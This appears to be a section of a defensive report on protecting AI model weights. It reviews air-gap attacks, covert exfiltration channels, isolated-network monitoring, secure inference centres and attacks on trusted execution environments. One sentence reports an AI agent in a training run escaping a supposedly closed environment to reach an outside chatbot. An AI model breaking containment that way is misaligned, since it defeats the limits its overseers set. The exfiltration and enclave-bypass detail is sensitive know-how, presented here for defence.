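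Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the main example of sabotage across an air gap. It spread on USB drives by exploiting a flaw in how Windows handled shortcuts, so a user only had to view the drive's contents to infect the computer. It then damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing how the control equipment ran them. SecurityWeek notes that it also collected information about projects made with Siemens software, which engineers use to program industrial equipment. The public record is much clearer about the damage than about whether that information reached the attackers. The sabotage didn't require sending anything back to them, because the malware carried its own instructions.

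The group GoldenJackal attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and a government organisation in an EU country from 2022 to 2024. ESET couldn't determine how the group first got in, or which state, if any, it worked for. At the embassy, an infected computer with internet access put malware on a USB drive, probably disguised as a folder. When someone opened the folder on an isolated computer, the malware installed itself and wrote a description of that computer to the drive. Back on the connected computer, the malware sent this description to the attackers, who could send back more programs. Those programs ran automatically the next time someone plugged the drive into the isolated computer.

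ESET saw another GoldenJackal tool take files from a USB drive and send them over the internet, but never found the part that must have copied files from the isolated computer to the drive. The evidence that secrets left the isolated computer is therefore strong but incomplete. The evidence is weaker for Ramsay, malware that gathered Word, PDF and ZIP files in a hidden folder and spread by attaching itself to programs on removable drives. Schneier, in *Ramsay Malware*, reports that ESET couldn't work out how its operators retrieved the files.

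Attackers may also start with an organisation that is less careful than their target. Trend Micro watched the group Tropic Trooper move from a military hospital to the military's physically isolated network, using the USB malware USBferry. The group understood that the military probably had stricter controls, such as checking drives on a quarantined machine. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the hospital might be a contractor who brings diagnostic software to repair the cooling system.

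States are still developing these tools. In December 2025, the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign by APT37, a group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes how it began with a malicious shortcut that displayed an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article while installing malware. One tool then replaced the files on a USB drive with shortcuts of the same names, which would infect the next computer when someone clicked on them. Another used a hidden folder on the drive to carry commands in and stolen data out. Park does not name any isolated network that the group entered this way, so the campaign is evidence of the group's capabilities but not of a successful theft.

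These cases probably leave out some successful attacks. ESET learns about new malware from its software on customers' computers, and isolated computers don't send reports to ESET. Several of the 17 sets of malware had been active for years before anyone described them publicly.

The techniques are still worth knowing because simple measures would block most of them. A company can disable USB ports on most machines, allow only drives it has issued, and prevent programs from running off a drive. Although all 17 ran on Windows and AI training clusters usually run Linux, developers are still at risk because researchers' own computers may not run Linux, and a state that wanted a developer's models could write a Linux version.

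Stealing weights this way would take much longer than stealing documents. Suppose malware could hide two gigabytes on a drive that crossed the air gap once every working day. A one-terabyte model would take 500 trips, or about two years. A version compressed to 144 gigabytes would take 72 trips, or a little over three months. A company that allows large drives to leave the network can't count on even this much delay.

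### Sound, light, radio and power

Researchers have also shown that malware can send data out of an isolated computer without a removable drive or a cable. It might vary the speed of a fan so that a nearby phone can pick up the pattern in the sound, or flash the light on a hard drive. Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have built many of these covert channels, which send data through something not designed for communication.

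The table gives approximate results from their laboratory work. An attacker wouldn't necessarily get the highest rate at the longest distance.

| Channel | Range | Highest rate | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat passing between two computers | 40 centimetres | 8 bits an hour | 32 hours | 114 million years |
| Fan noise | 8 metres | 900 bits an hour | 17 minutes | 1 million years |
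| Radio waves from a display cable | 7 metres | 480 bits a second | Half a second | 530 years |
| Changes in power use | A tap on the computer's power line | 1,000 bits a second | A quarter of a second | 250 years |
| Hard-drive light | Needs a clear view of the light | 4,000 bits a second | Less than a tenth of a second | 63 years |

These channels mainly threaten passwords and encryption keys, as do the leaked signals that TEMPEST measures block. Even if a thief compressed the terabyte to 144 gigabytes, the fastest channel would need about nine years to send it. An attacker could try to use hundreds of machines at once, but he would need receivers close enough to pick up all the signals and tell them apart.

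All these channels need malware on the isolated computer and a receiver within range, so the attacker must already have found a way in. ESET found no confirmed attack that used one, despite some alleged sightings, and argues that defenders should deal with USB drives first. That priority makes sense for most organisations, although the most capable states could have used covert channels undetected. The shielding and phone bans in SL5's red zones would help against several channels, and a room without windows stops anyone outside from watching the lights.

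### Isolation that depends on settings

Some networks that people call isolated are still cabled to other networks and rely on software to block the traffic. For example, a firewall might refuse all connections from outside, or one physical server might run separate virtual machines for secret and ordinary work.

In 2025, Sygnia, a company that investigates break-ins, described a group linked to China that it called Fire Ant. The group took over VMware's software for managing virtual machines, as well as network equipment, and used them to reach systems that their owners had considered isolated. Sygnia calls the campaign espionage, so any stolen data probably left through the same equipment.

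The other campaign, Operation Highland, became public in 2026. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) links it to a group called Velvet Ant, which entered through internet-connected systems and moved to networks that outsiders couldn't reach directly. SecurityBrief New Zealand quotes a Sygnia investigator who found traces dating back to 2016. The intruders had altered trusted parts of the system, including login software, which made their activity hard to detect with tools that look for known malicious files. Investigators also found a keystroke log more than five years old, which shows that the group was collecting information but not how much it took.

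Neither group needed to cross an air gap, because a path already existed. AI systems can also find such paths. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in a training run had got out of a supposedly closed environment and reached an outside chatbot.

An attacker can't connect physically isolated networks by changing a setting; somebody has to carry a device across, plug in a cable or install a transmitter. In the simplest arrangement, each user has a separate computer for each network. Daughety and colleagues call this a "swivel-chair setup" because the user turns from one screen to the other. It costs more than running two virtual machines on one computer, but an intruder who takes over one computer doesn't automatically gain a path to the other.

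Software isolation can still be worthwhile because it is cheaper and works in rented data centres, and a small, formally verified system may be much harder to break than an ordinary one. But the company has to trust the software that separates the virtual machines, the people who configure it and every system they use to manage it. Cliche and colleagues warn that one compromised virtual machine can endanger the others on the same server.

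A company can find out which kind of isolation it has by tracing every cable from the protected machines, including those administrators use for remote repairs. If any cable leads to equipment that also connects to an outside network, and only a password or firewall rule stops data from flowing between the two, an intruder who gains an administrator's access may be able to remove that barrier from another country.

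## Keeping detection current inside an air-gapped network

A company still has to look for intruders inside its air-gapped network, but most of the tools and people it would normally rely on need an outside connection.

### What stops working without a connection

Threat-intelligence platforms normally fetch new indicators over the internet, and many security products send records of suspicious activity to their maker's cloud for analysis. F5's *AI security for air-gapped networks* lists licence checks, policy updates, threat feeds and telemetry (the reports a product sends to its maker) among the functions that need a connection in most AI security tools. F5 sells products for isolated networks, so it has a reason to stress the problem. But a product that can't download new rules will keep using its old ones, and it may not warn users that they are months out of date.

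Many companies also pay outside analysts to watch their alerts or investigate break-ins. These analysts can't log in to an isolated network, and the red-zone rules that Thiergart and colleagues propose would let them visit only under escort.

The company also loses warnings from outsiders who notice an attack first. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and reports that the victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases. In the other 48%, the victim presumably heard from somebody else, such as the police, a security company or the attacker demanding money. An outsider watching a hacker's server can see which companies' machines connect to it, but a machine on an isolated network will never connect to it.

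### Importing threat intelligence

The company can first use ordinary connected machines to collect the feeds, remove duplicates and drop entries that couldn't match anything inside the isolated network. VMware offers a tool that exports feeds as files for isolated servers running Carbon Black, a security product. The available feeds include lists of malicious domains and exit nodes for Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Isolated machines can't reach either, so a developer could leave both lists out.

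The connected machines then pack the remaining entries into a bundle. ThreatQuotient's *About Air Gapped Data Sync* describes a product that exports chosen indicators with their context and origin, and loads them on the other side with a second command. The context is especially useful inside the air-gapped network, where an analyst can't search the internet to find out what a matched file does. The bundle should therefore include the full reports behind the indicators.

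Next, the company signs the bundle, and the isolated network rejects it if the signature doesn't match. StellaOps' *Offline Sync Flow*, the documentation of a small software project, has one administrator export the bundle and another check and import it. An attacker who had taken over the first administrator's computer would still have to get past the second administrator's checks.

A valid signature doesn't make the contents correct. If an attacker added the fingerprint of a legitimate training program to an open threat feed, the signed bundle would carry that false entry into the network. Staff should test new rules on a spare machine that has the network's usual software, and shouldn't let an imported rule delete or block files automatically.

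The bundle goes through the same staging area as other imports, then crosses on a write-once disc or through an inward-pointing data diode. The platform inside compares the bundle's contents with new activity and stored logs. The platform also needs updates. *Bridging the Gap* (Dauster, 2024) describes a tool that updates MISP from files carried in by hand and keeps the old version in case the new one fails.

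The limit on outgoing data makes weight enclaves harder to monitor. Suppose an enclave produces 100 gigabytes of logs a day and may send out 10 kilobytes a second, or 864 megabytes a day. Sending out one day's logs would take about 116 days, even if the model answered no questions in that time. The company would have to search the logs inside the enclave and send out only the alerts, or move the logs on encrypted drives. Any search program in the enclave would need testing and signing first.

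People inside the network must then investigate each match. They need the skills to take malware apart and the authority to stop a training run, which can be expensive. The company needs enough of them to cover nights and holidays, and must vet them all.

Isolated networks are common outside AI development. Owl Cyber Defense's *How Can SIEM Work with Air-Gapped Networks?* lists secret government systems, nuclear power, oil and gas production, and core banking as examples. Vendors' manuals show that companies can import threat intelligence into such networks, but not how many intruders they catch with it. None of this experience comes from AI developers, and no AI developer is known to have published an account of running such a process. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to collect indicators from outside sources and pass them to their security staff, but their draft doesn't explain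 how to bring the indicators into the isolated network, how long to keep logs or how to share findings.

### How long to keep logs

Suppose a software package containing malware enters the isolated network on day 0. Researchers publish the malware's fingerprint on day 30, and the company brings the fingerprint inside with its next weekly import on day 37. If the company keeps logs for 30 days, its oldest records are from day 7, so it may find the malware's later activity but has lost the record of how it arrived. With a year of logs, the company can find the package, see who imported it and list every machine that installed it.

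A connected company could have searched on day 30, when 30 days of logs would just have reached back to day 0. In this example, the isolated company loses the first traces because it waits a week for the import. But a longer wait matters little if the logs go back far enough, so keeping logs longer may be cheaper than importing every day.

State hackers often stay hidden much longer than 37 days. Mandiant's median for espionage cases in 2025 was 122 days, so a company that kept logs for the common 90 days would have lost the records of how more than half of them began. Google Cloud reports an average of 393 days for BRICKSTORM intrusions. Investigators often couldn't tell how those intruders had got in, because the victims no longer had logs from the time.

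| Logs kept for | Indicator arrives on day 37 | Indicator arrives on day 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | First traces gone | First traces gone |
| 90 days | First traces found | First traces gone |
| 1 year | First traces found | First traces gone |
| 30 months | First traces found | First traces found |

The US government used to require the longest of these periods. According to Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*, a 2021 rule made federal agencies keep logs for 30 months. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility to Defend Against Evolving Cyber Threats* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, replaced that rule in May. Agencies must now be able to search logs immediately for six months and retrieve them for a year. Vought's reason was that keeping vast quantities of logs with no clear use had proved impractical and too expensive for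 most agencies. The one-year minimum is four weeks shorter than BRICKSTORM's average stay. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, so it doesn't show how long classified networks keep their logs.

An AI developer can't record all of its network traffic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that ordinary monitoring may be infeasible at the speeds of an AI cluster. If 10,000 chips each sent 50 gigabytes a second to other chips, a full recording would fill twenty-five 20-terabyte drives every second. The developer would have to record only which machines communicated and how much data they sent.

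Some of the most useful records are small. A register of every imported file, with its fingerprint, date and destination, might take 200 bytes per entry. Ten million files a year would need only two gigabytes, so the company could keep the register forever. Thiergart and colleagues similarly propose that companies record which version of a detector screened each piece of training data, so that staff can scan it again when detectors improve.

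The company could also keep a copy of the register outside the air gap. Analysts there could check a new fingerprint on day 30 and send a colleague inside with the warning the same day. But an attacker who stole the register would learn what software the isolated network runs, and therefore which flaws to study. Storing only the fingerprints wouldn't hide much, because anyone can calculate the fingerprints of public software and compare them with the stolen ones.

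### Which intelligence is still useful inside

The addresses of attackers' servers, which make up much of an ordinary threat intelligence feed, lose most of their value inside an air-gapped network. Malware on an isolated machine may still try to contact its server, but the machine has little reason to look for any internet address, so a rule can flag every attempt without a list. The company should keep using the address lists on its office network, where an attack on the isolated one may begin.

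| Intelligence | Value inside | How staff can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of outside servers | Low | Flag any attempt to reach the internet |
| File fingerprints | Moderate, but often short-lived | Search the import register and stored files |
| Malware that spreads on drives | High | Check drives and the machines that read them |
| Attackers' behaviour | High | Write rules for logins, copying and changes to accounts |
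| Supplier and hardware warnings | High | Find the affected parts and inspect or replace them |
| Signs of a dishonest insider | High | Compare them with access records and staff reports |

A file fingerprint detects malware only if the attacker reuses the file. The Stack's *SaaS firms urged to threat hunt for BRICKSTORM* quotes Mandiant as finding that the group behind BRICKSTORM didn't reuse malware samples or the domains of its control servers. Indicators from one victim were therefore nearly useless for detecting the group at another.

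The group's behaviour is easier to look for. In at least two cases, it used VMware's management software to copy virtual machines that held passwords and other secrets. It then took files from the copies without switching them on, so their security software never ran. A developer that uses virtual machines on its isolated network could flag any copying of those that hold secrets. The rule would work whether the intruder got in over the internet or through a USB drive.

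Warnings about suppliers are still useful because the air gap doesn't change what is inside the equipment. If a network-card maker discovers tampering in its firmware, the developer needs an up-to-date inventory inside the network to identify which machines contain that card.

An isolated network may also produce fewer false alarms. If it records five million events a day, instead of the 100 million in the earlier example, the same detection rules would raise about 50 false alarms instead of 1,000. One analyst could check them in a little over eight hours. But this advantage would shrink if AI agents ran unfamiliar experiments on the network all day, because much of their normal work would look unusual.

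### Patches that wait for the next import

Software makers often reveal a flaw when they publish its fix, which attackers can study to learn how to exploit the flaw. Many attackers exploit flaws even earlier, and Mandiant estimates that in 2025 the first known attack came an average of seven days before the patch.

If attackers start using a flaw seven days before its patch is released, a connected company that installs the patch within a day is exposed for up to eight days. An isolated network that waits up to seven days for the next import, and three more for testing, is exposed for up to 17 days. If the affected machines are in the middle of a training run, the company may wait several more weeks to restart them.

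The air gap makes many of these flaws harder to use. For example, a hacker can't exploit a flaw in a login page they can't reach. The urgent flaws are those that take effect when a machine opens a file or reads a drive, like the shortcut flaw that Stuxnet used, and those that let an ordinary user become an administrator. ESET warned in 2021 that isolation doesn't stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems. It added that up-to-date security software on the machines can block several kinds of attack on unpatched flaws.

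A patch may itself be malicious, so a company could hold routine updates for two weeks in case somebody discovers tampering, but bring in urgent fixes as soon as it has tested them. It can also send a warning into the network before a patch is ready, so that staff could switch off the vulnerable feature or stop accepting the file type that triggers the flaw.

### Getting findings out

If staff find new malware on the isolated network, other developers and the government would want to know about it, but anything that leaves the network could carry secrets. Logs contain the names of employees, machines and projects. A malware sample is riskier still, because the malware may have stored stolen documents inside its own file, and sending the sample to an outside laboratory could expose them.

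The safest report is short and written from scratch by a person. A common type of file fingerprint has 64 characters, so an analyst can copy it onto paper. A 256-bit encryption key written the same way is just as long and looks just as random, so a dishonest employee could smuggle out a key by calling it a fingerprint. To prevent this, a second person should recalculate the fingerprint from the malware before approving the report.

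Software can help with larger volumes. MISP (2022) provides a filter called misp-guard, which inspects entries on their way to another organisation's MISP server and blocks those that break the owner's rules. A rule could block any entry that contains a project's code name, but it wouldn't catch a secret training method described in ordinary words, so a person who knows what is secret still has to read the text.

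Government investigators usually want the original logs. Vought's memorandum requires federal agencies to give logs to CISA and the FBI on request after a suspected break-in, as far as the law allows. The memorandum does not require this of AI companies. A developer could invite investigators to examine the logs on site instead of sending them out, but it would have to keep or destroy any drives the investigators had used there.

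Even a developer that is willing to share details of an attack may struggle to describe it. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the industry has no common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or tampering with a checkpoint. One company might report "unauthorised file access" where another would report an attempt to steal a model, and software that compares the two reports could miss the connection. If a state uses a tool on one company's isolated network and the company doesn't report it, other developers will still not know about the tool.

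## Running models for users on isolated systems

An isolated network can work for a company's own researchers, who can sit in a guarded building and wait for imports. Customers are harder to accommodate because their questions have to reach the machines that hold the weights, and the answers have to get back. An attacker can also sign up as a customer and gain a legitimate way to send input to those machines.

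Serving customers also takes more copies of the weights than training does. A company can train a model in one data centre, but running it for millions of people, called inference, takes many machines in many places. Jang notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic works with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and uses chips designed by Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. Each chip has its own security design, so the weights are only as safe as the weakest chip or data centre that holds them. If 20 sites each had an independent 1% chance of having the weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18%.

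A company can protect an ordinary online service against criminals fairly quickly. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, and proposes that companies introduce them in six to 12 months. SL3 isn't designed to stop states. To defend against them, a developer can isolate the service and accept fewer users, or keep it online and use hardware that hides the weights from the rest of the computer.

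### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that run finished models at SL5. The design splits the system into strictly separated partitions, uses one-way data diodes, and relies on formally verified rules for messages between partitions. It aims to protect the weights, the algorithms and the users' data from theft and tampering.

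In a simple version of such a design, one partition would receive questions, another would hold the weights and run the model, and a third would send out the answers. Diodes would let data move only in that order. An attacker who took over the receiving partition could send the model malicious questions but couldn't pull the weights back through the diode. To steal them, the attacker would also have to take over the partition that holds the weights, then get the stolen data past the checks on outgoing answers. The exit is still the weak point, because the centre can't serve users without sending answers out.

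Formal verification can make the checks more trustworthy. Engineers write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what a component must do, and then prove that the component meets it for every possible input. For example, they might specify that the exit passes only one message for each question, in a fixed format and no longer than 4,000 bytes. Testing can't establish this because there are too many possible inputs. A 16-byte message header alone has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

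Proofs take a lot of work, however. The proof for the seL4 operating-system core took about 200,000 lines to cover fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and Linux, which AI companies usually run, has tens of millions. RAND therefore wants a centre to have as few features as possible, each built for its purpose, and reserves formal methods for the components that need the most assurance. It calls the process "concept-to-circuit" because engineers carry the security requirements from the first idea down to the hardware.

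A proof also covers only what its specification states, and nobody can write a mathematical specification of a good answer. The proof might show that a verified centre sends each answer only to the person who asked, but the centre could still be running a poisoned model whose answers are unsafe to follow.

The centre's software is fixed, so attackers have no regular updates to hijack, and engineers don't have to repeat their proofs every week. But any flaw the engineers missed would stay until they replaced the software, and a model with a new architecture might not run at all. The design also restricts who and what can enter the building. Comer and Young also restrict physical inputs in their similar design, which treats the data centre as a factory. A centre run this way would probably need a large stock of spare parts, all inspected in advance.

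RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends secure inference centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence agency that sends thousands of similar documents to one model could probably work within these limits, but a programmer whose AI agent needs to search the web and install software could not.

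RAND says companies could build such a centre now with proven technologies, although in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The newer claim covers a narrower task, since the centre only has to run a finished model for a limited group of users. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the complete system has no track record, even if its parts do. Isolating the centre also won't protect the weights if a thief can copy them from the network where the company trained the model.

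### Models on classified networks

Governments already run commercial models on isolated networks. In May 2024, after 18 months of work, Microsoft opened a GPT-4 service for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no internet connection. The model could read users' files but didn't learn from them, which prevented secrets in one analyst's question from turning up in an answer to someone else.

OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. Venado later moved to a classified network. The customer owns the machine that holds the model's weights, so OpenAI has to trust the laboratory's guards and staff to protect the weights. The laboratory has to trust that nobody tampered with the model before it arrived.

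Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, which customers can install in their own buildings and run without any connection to Google. It began offering its Gemini models on this system in 2025. Each customer that installs a Gemini model adds another site with a copy of the weights, and Google can't monitor those sites remotely.

The US Defense Department has been the largest source of new agreements. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026 its talks with Anthropic broke down because the company wouldn't drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks.

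Government users accept these systems mainly to avoid sending their data to an outside company. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report published by MIT, links the case for air-gapped models to concerns about security, privacy and control over data. Isolation also keeps outsiders from distilling the model through fraudulent accounts. But users lose several things that customers of a public service normally have.

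Users on isolated systems get new models later. GPT-4 had been public for about 14 months when Microsoft's isolated service opened, and OpenAI released its successor, GPT-4o, the same month. The new model had to go through its own transfer, testing and security approval before the agencies could use it. An agency may prefer an older model it has tested thoroughly, but it also waits longer for fixes when someone finds a way around the model's safeguards.

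The model can't search the web either. Agencies partly make up for this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a library of approved documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. Fortune (2026) describes secure systems of this kind for government users, in which the model works as a processing engine and the sensitive documents stay walled off. This suits an analyst writing about US Navy assets in the Persian Gulf, whose best sources are secret reports, but is less helpful to someone who needs the day's news.

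The developer also loses the ability to monitor how people use its model. Anthropic caught the hacking group GTG-1002 on its own service, but on a classified network its staff would see nothing unless the agency gave cleared employees access to the records. The agency therefore has to monitor its own users, and the people who design that monitoring may have little experience of AI misuse, such as a dishonest analyst asking the model for help stealing documents. The developer has just as much trouble telling whether the agency itself follows the contract, which is part of why the terms matter so much in the negotiations.

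### Encrypted weights on a connected machine

Confidential computing keeps the service online but uses special hardware to hide the weights from the machine's owner and from anyone who has hacked its operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer could use this approach to run a model in another company's data centre.

Encryption ordinarily protects model weights in storage or as they cross a network. The weights have to be decrypted when the model answers a question, because methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are far too slow for large models. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the hardware whose memory even the operating system can't read.

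The developer encrypts the weights and uploads them to ordinary storage, where a copy is useless without the decryption key. A small program called a loader then starts inside the TEE. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the loader and uses its own secret key to sign both the fingerprint and the loader's fresh public key. This signed statement is called an attestation.

The loader sends the attestation to a key server, which checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version the developer approved. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches, the server encrypts the weights' decryption key with the loader's public key, so that only this loader can read it. The loader then decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts answering questions. If a hacker had altered the loader, it would fail the server's check and never receive the key.

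The developer and the data-centre company must both trust the loader, since a malicious one could leak the weights or the users' questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend opening its source code to everyone involved. Each party can then build the program on its own computers and compare the results. If they are identical, nobody has secretly added anything to the program. The loader shouldn't contain secrets, because others can take it apart.

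Security also depends on who controls the key server. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, but a hacker who took over the developer's administrator account there could change the access rules and give himself the key. The developer could avoid this risk by running its own server, but it would then have to build a secure server and protect the connection to it. RAND's top two levels effectively require a third arrangement, in which the key originates inside the TEE and never leaves. For a particularly dangerous model, the developer could also keep the key server offline except when starting the model.

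These recommendations aren't independent support for RAND's levels, because the chief executive of Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, according to the company.

Old loaders are a less obvious danger. If the developer replaces a flawed version but forgets to make the key server reject it, an attacker could start that version, receive the key through a valid attestation, and then use the flaw to access the weights. Attackers can also steal the encrypted weights and keep them in case the key leaks later or a quantum computer can break the encryption.

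NVIDIA has published a design that would let a developer's encrypted model run in a customer's building. The developer keeps control of the weights, and the customer decides what goes into the model and where the answers go. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released an open standard for the conditions a machine must meet before it gets the key to decrypt a model. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that the standard's 91 public tests use artificial hardware evidence, so passing them shows that the program's logic works but not that a particular machine is secure. OPAQUE says it has separately run the process on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware.

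The slowdown seems small. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports up to 98% of normal inference performance. That is the manufacturer's own best case, and small jobs slow down more because encryption adds a delay to each one. But attestation usually happens only once, when the model starts, so it doesn't delay every question.

A TEE doesn't fix flaws in the software that runs inside it. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application flaws and attempts to shut down a service among the threats its system doesn't cover. If a customer could send a question that exploited a flaw in the loader, they could run their own code in the one place where the weights are readable. If the developer also uses the TEE to hide customers' questions from its own staff, it has to run its misuse monitoring inside the TEE or do without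 it.

### Gaps in the accelerators

Most of a model's calculations run on accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), rather than on a computer's main processor (CPU), so the protection has to cover accelerators too. A developer can attach an unprotected accelerator to a TEE on the CPU, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't fully secure, because data travels between the two unencrypted. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts that connection, and its newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between accelerators.

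Researchers disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell chips encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the older H100 leaves its memory unprotected and that Blackwell's B100 adds encryption, though no cloud company then offered the B100 in confidential mode. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that both generations store the weights unencrypted and only control which programs may read them, because encryption would slow every calculation too much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes weights in GPU memory as protected, which could fit either account. A developer worried about spies with laboratory equipment should get a clear answer from NVIDIA before relying on the chip.

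Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Blackwell doesn't do this because it depends on the CPU's TEE to isolate its memory and verify its code. They also warn that an attacker could combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to get data out. One possible remedy is Ascend-CC, a research design in which the accelerator checks the order of its tasks and doesn't have to trust the CPU. Another is to merge many operations into a few larger programs and verify that they can't leak data, alone or in combination. Chip makers take years to add security features, so developers have to ask for them well in advance.

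Attackers can also exploit memory errors. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some memory cells so often that it changes the values in neighbouring ones. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes a program that used Rowhammer to read all of a GPU's memory and recovered another program's secret key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. In this scenario, the attacker could already run code on a desktop or workstation GPU. A developer that runs only signed programs and doesn't share its accelerators with strangers would be much less exposed.

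### Physical attacks on the protected memory

In 2025 researchers showed that cheap hardware could defeat the TEEs of the leading makers of server processors. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, says the interposer it built for an attack called Battering RAM cost less than €50. Battering RAM and another attack, WireTap, worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. In October 2025 a team mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail takes three minutes, although the attacker must also control the operating system's core.

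*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to a shared weakness. The processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, as long as the key doesn't change. Someone who watches long enough can learn which encrypted results stand for which values without breaking the encryption. The makers built this method into the hardware, so a proper fix needs new chips. AMD has a feature meant to hide the encrypted results, but The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they had it switched on and it wasn't enough.

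The damage can spread beyond the machine under attack. According to the researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, TEE.fail also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the Intel or AMD processor beside it. An attacker who extracts the attestation signing key could set up an ordinary computer, claim that it has a TEE and request the key that decrypts the weights. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether someone has stolen the signing key from the hardware.

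Guards at the developer's data centre may not prevent this, because the attacker can buy the same kind of server and take it apart in their own laboratory. The key server should therefore identify the individual machine requesting the key, and release the key only to machines that the developer knows are in guarded buildings. The attacker would then have to tamper with one of those machines.

Intel and AMD don't plan to defend against these attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, but these are likely to be expensive. When they published, there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

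The makers' position is reasonable for most customers. A bank that rents a cloud server mainly fears remote hackers, and the cloud company guards the building. But a state can bribe a technician or intercept a server on its way to the data centre. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's top two levels require a TEE that protects against physical attacks, so by the makers' own account these processors don't qualify. This weakness matters most when the model runs in a customer's building, because the customer can open the server at any time.

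Keeping attackers out of the building doesn't stop every attack either. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which both need an interposer, among the 2026 papers of a leading security conference. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that used only software to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. A developer that accepts attestations from several generations of chips has to be ready to stop accepting a generation as soon as researchers break it.

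A developer can combine confidential computing with isolation, so that a hacker who crosses the air gap still finds encrypted weights. The table rates each option separately and assumes that each operator does its job well. Nobody has tested the options against the same attackers, so the ratings are judgements.

| Option | Attackers it could stop | Who can use the model | How fast updates arrive | Main remaining risks |
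|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | Most criminals and many insiders, if it meets SL3 | Anyone with an account | Hours or days | State hackers who take over the servers; distillation |
| Confidential computing | Also remote hackers and cloud administrators who control the host computer but can't break the TEE | Anyone with an account | Days, because the developer must approve each new loader | Physical attacks; stolen attestation keys; flaws in the loader or chip |
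| Isolated government cloud | Hackers whose only way in is the internet | Approved users on a classified network | Weeks or months | Insiders; infected imports; misuse that the developer can't see |
| Secure inference centre | By design, most operations by the most capable states, though nobody has shown this in practice | A small group that can accept limited connectivity | Slowest, because the software is fixed | Mistakes in the specification; tampered hardware; theft of the weights before they arrive |

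## Whether to build for the strongest attackers

Parts of SL5 take years to build, so a company that puts it off may not be able to get it in time. Delay is tempting because the companies that might need SL5 probably haven't finished SL3.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, which should stop crime syndicates and insiders but not states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the rating came from two unnamed people and that Reuters couldn't verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has looked into how both companies protect their models. She said the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

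*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself, in its August risk report, described sophisticated insiders and state hackers who combine several new zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer's security was good enough. This confirms that Anthropic doesn't claim to stop states, but not that it falls short of SL3. Anthropic says RAND's assessors couldn't see its internal systems. If so, they could have missed a good defence as easily as a serious flaw.

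Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that OpenAI called protecting its models a priority and said it had many layers of security, some of which use AI. Anthropic said it needed to invest more in defending against advanced states and called for cooperation with the government. Neither company's answer included details that outsiders could check.

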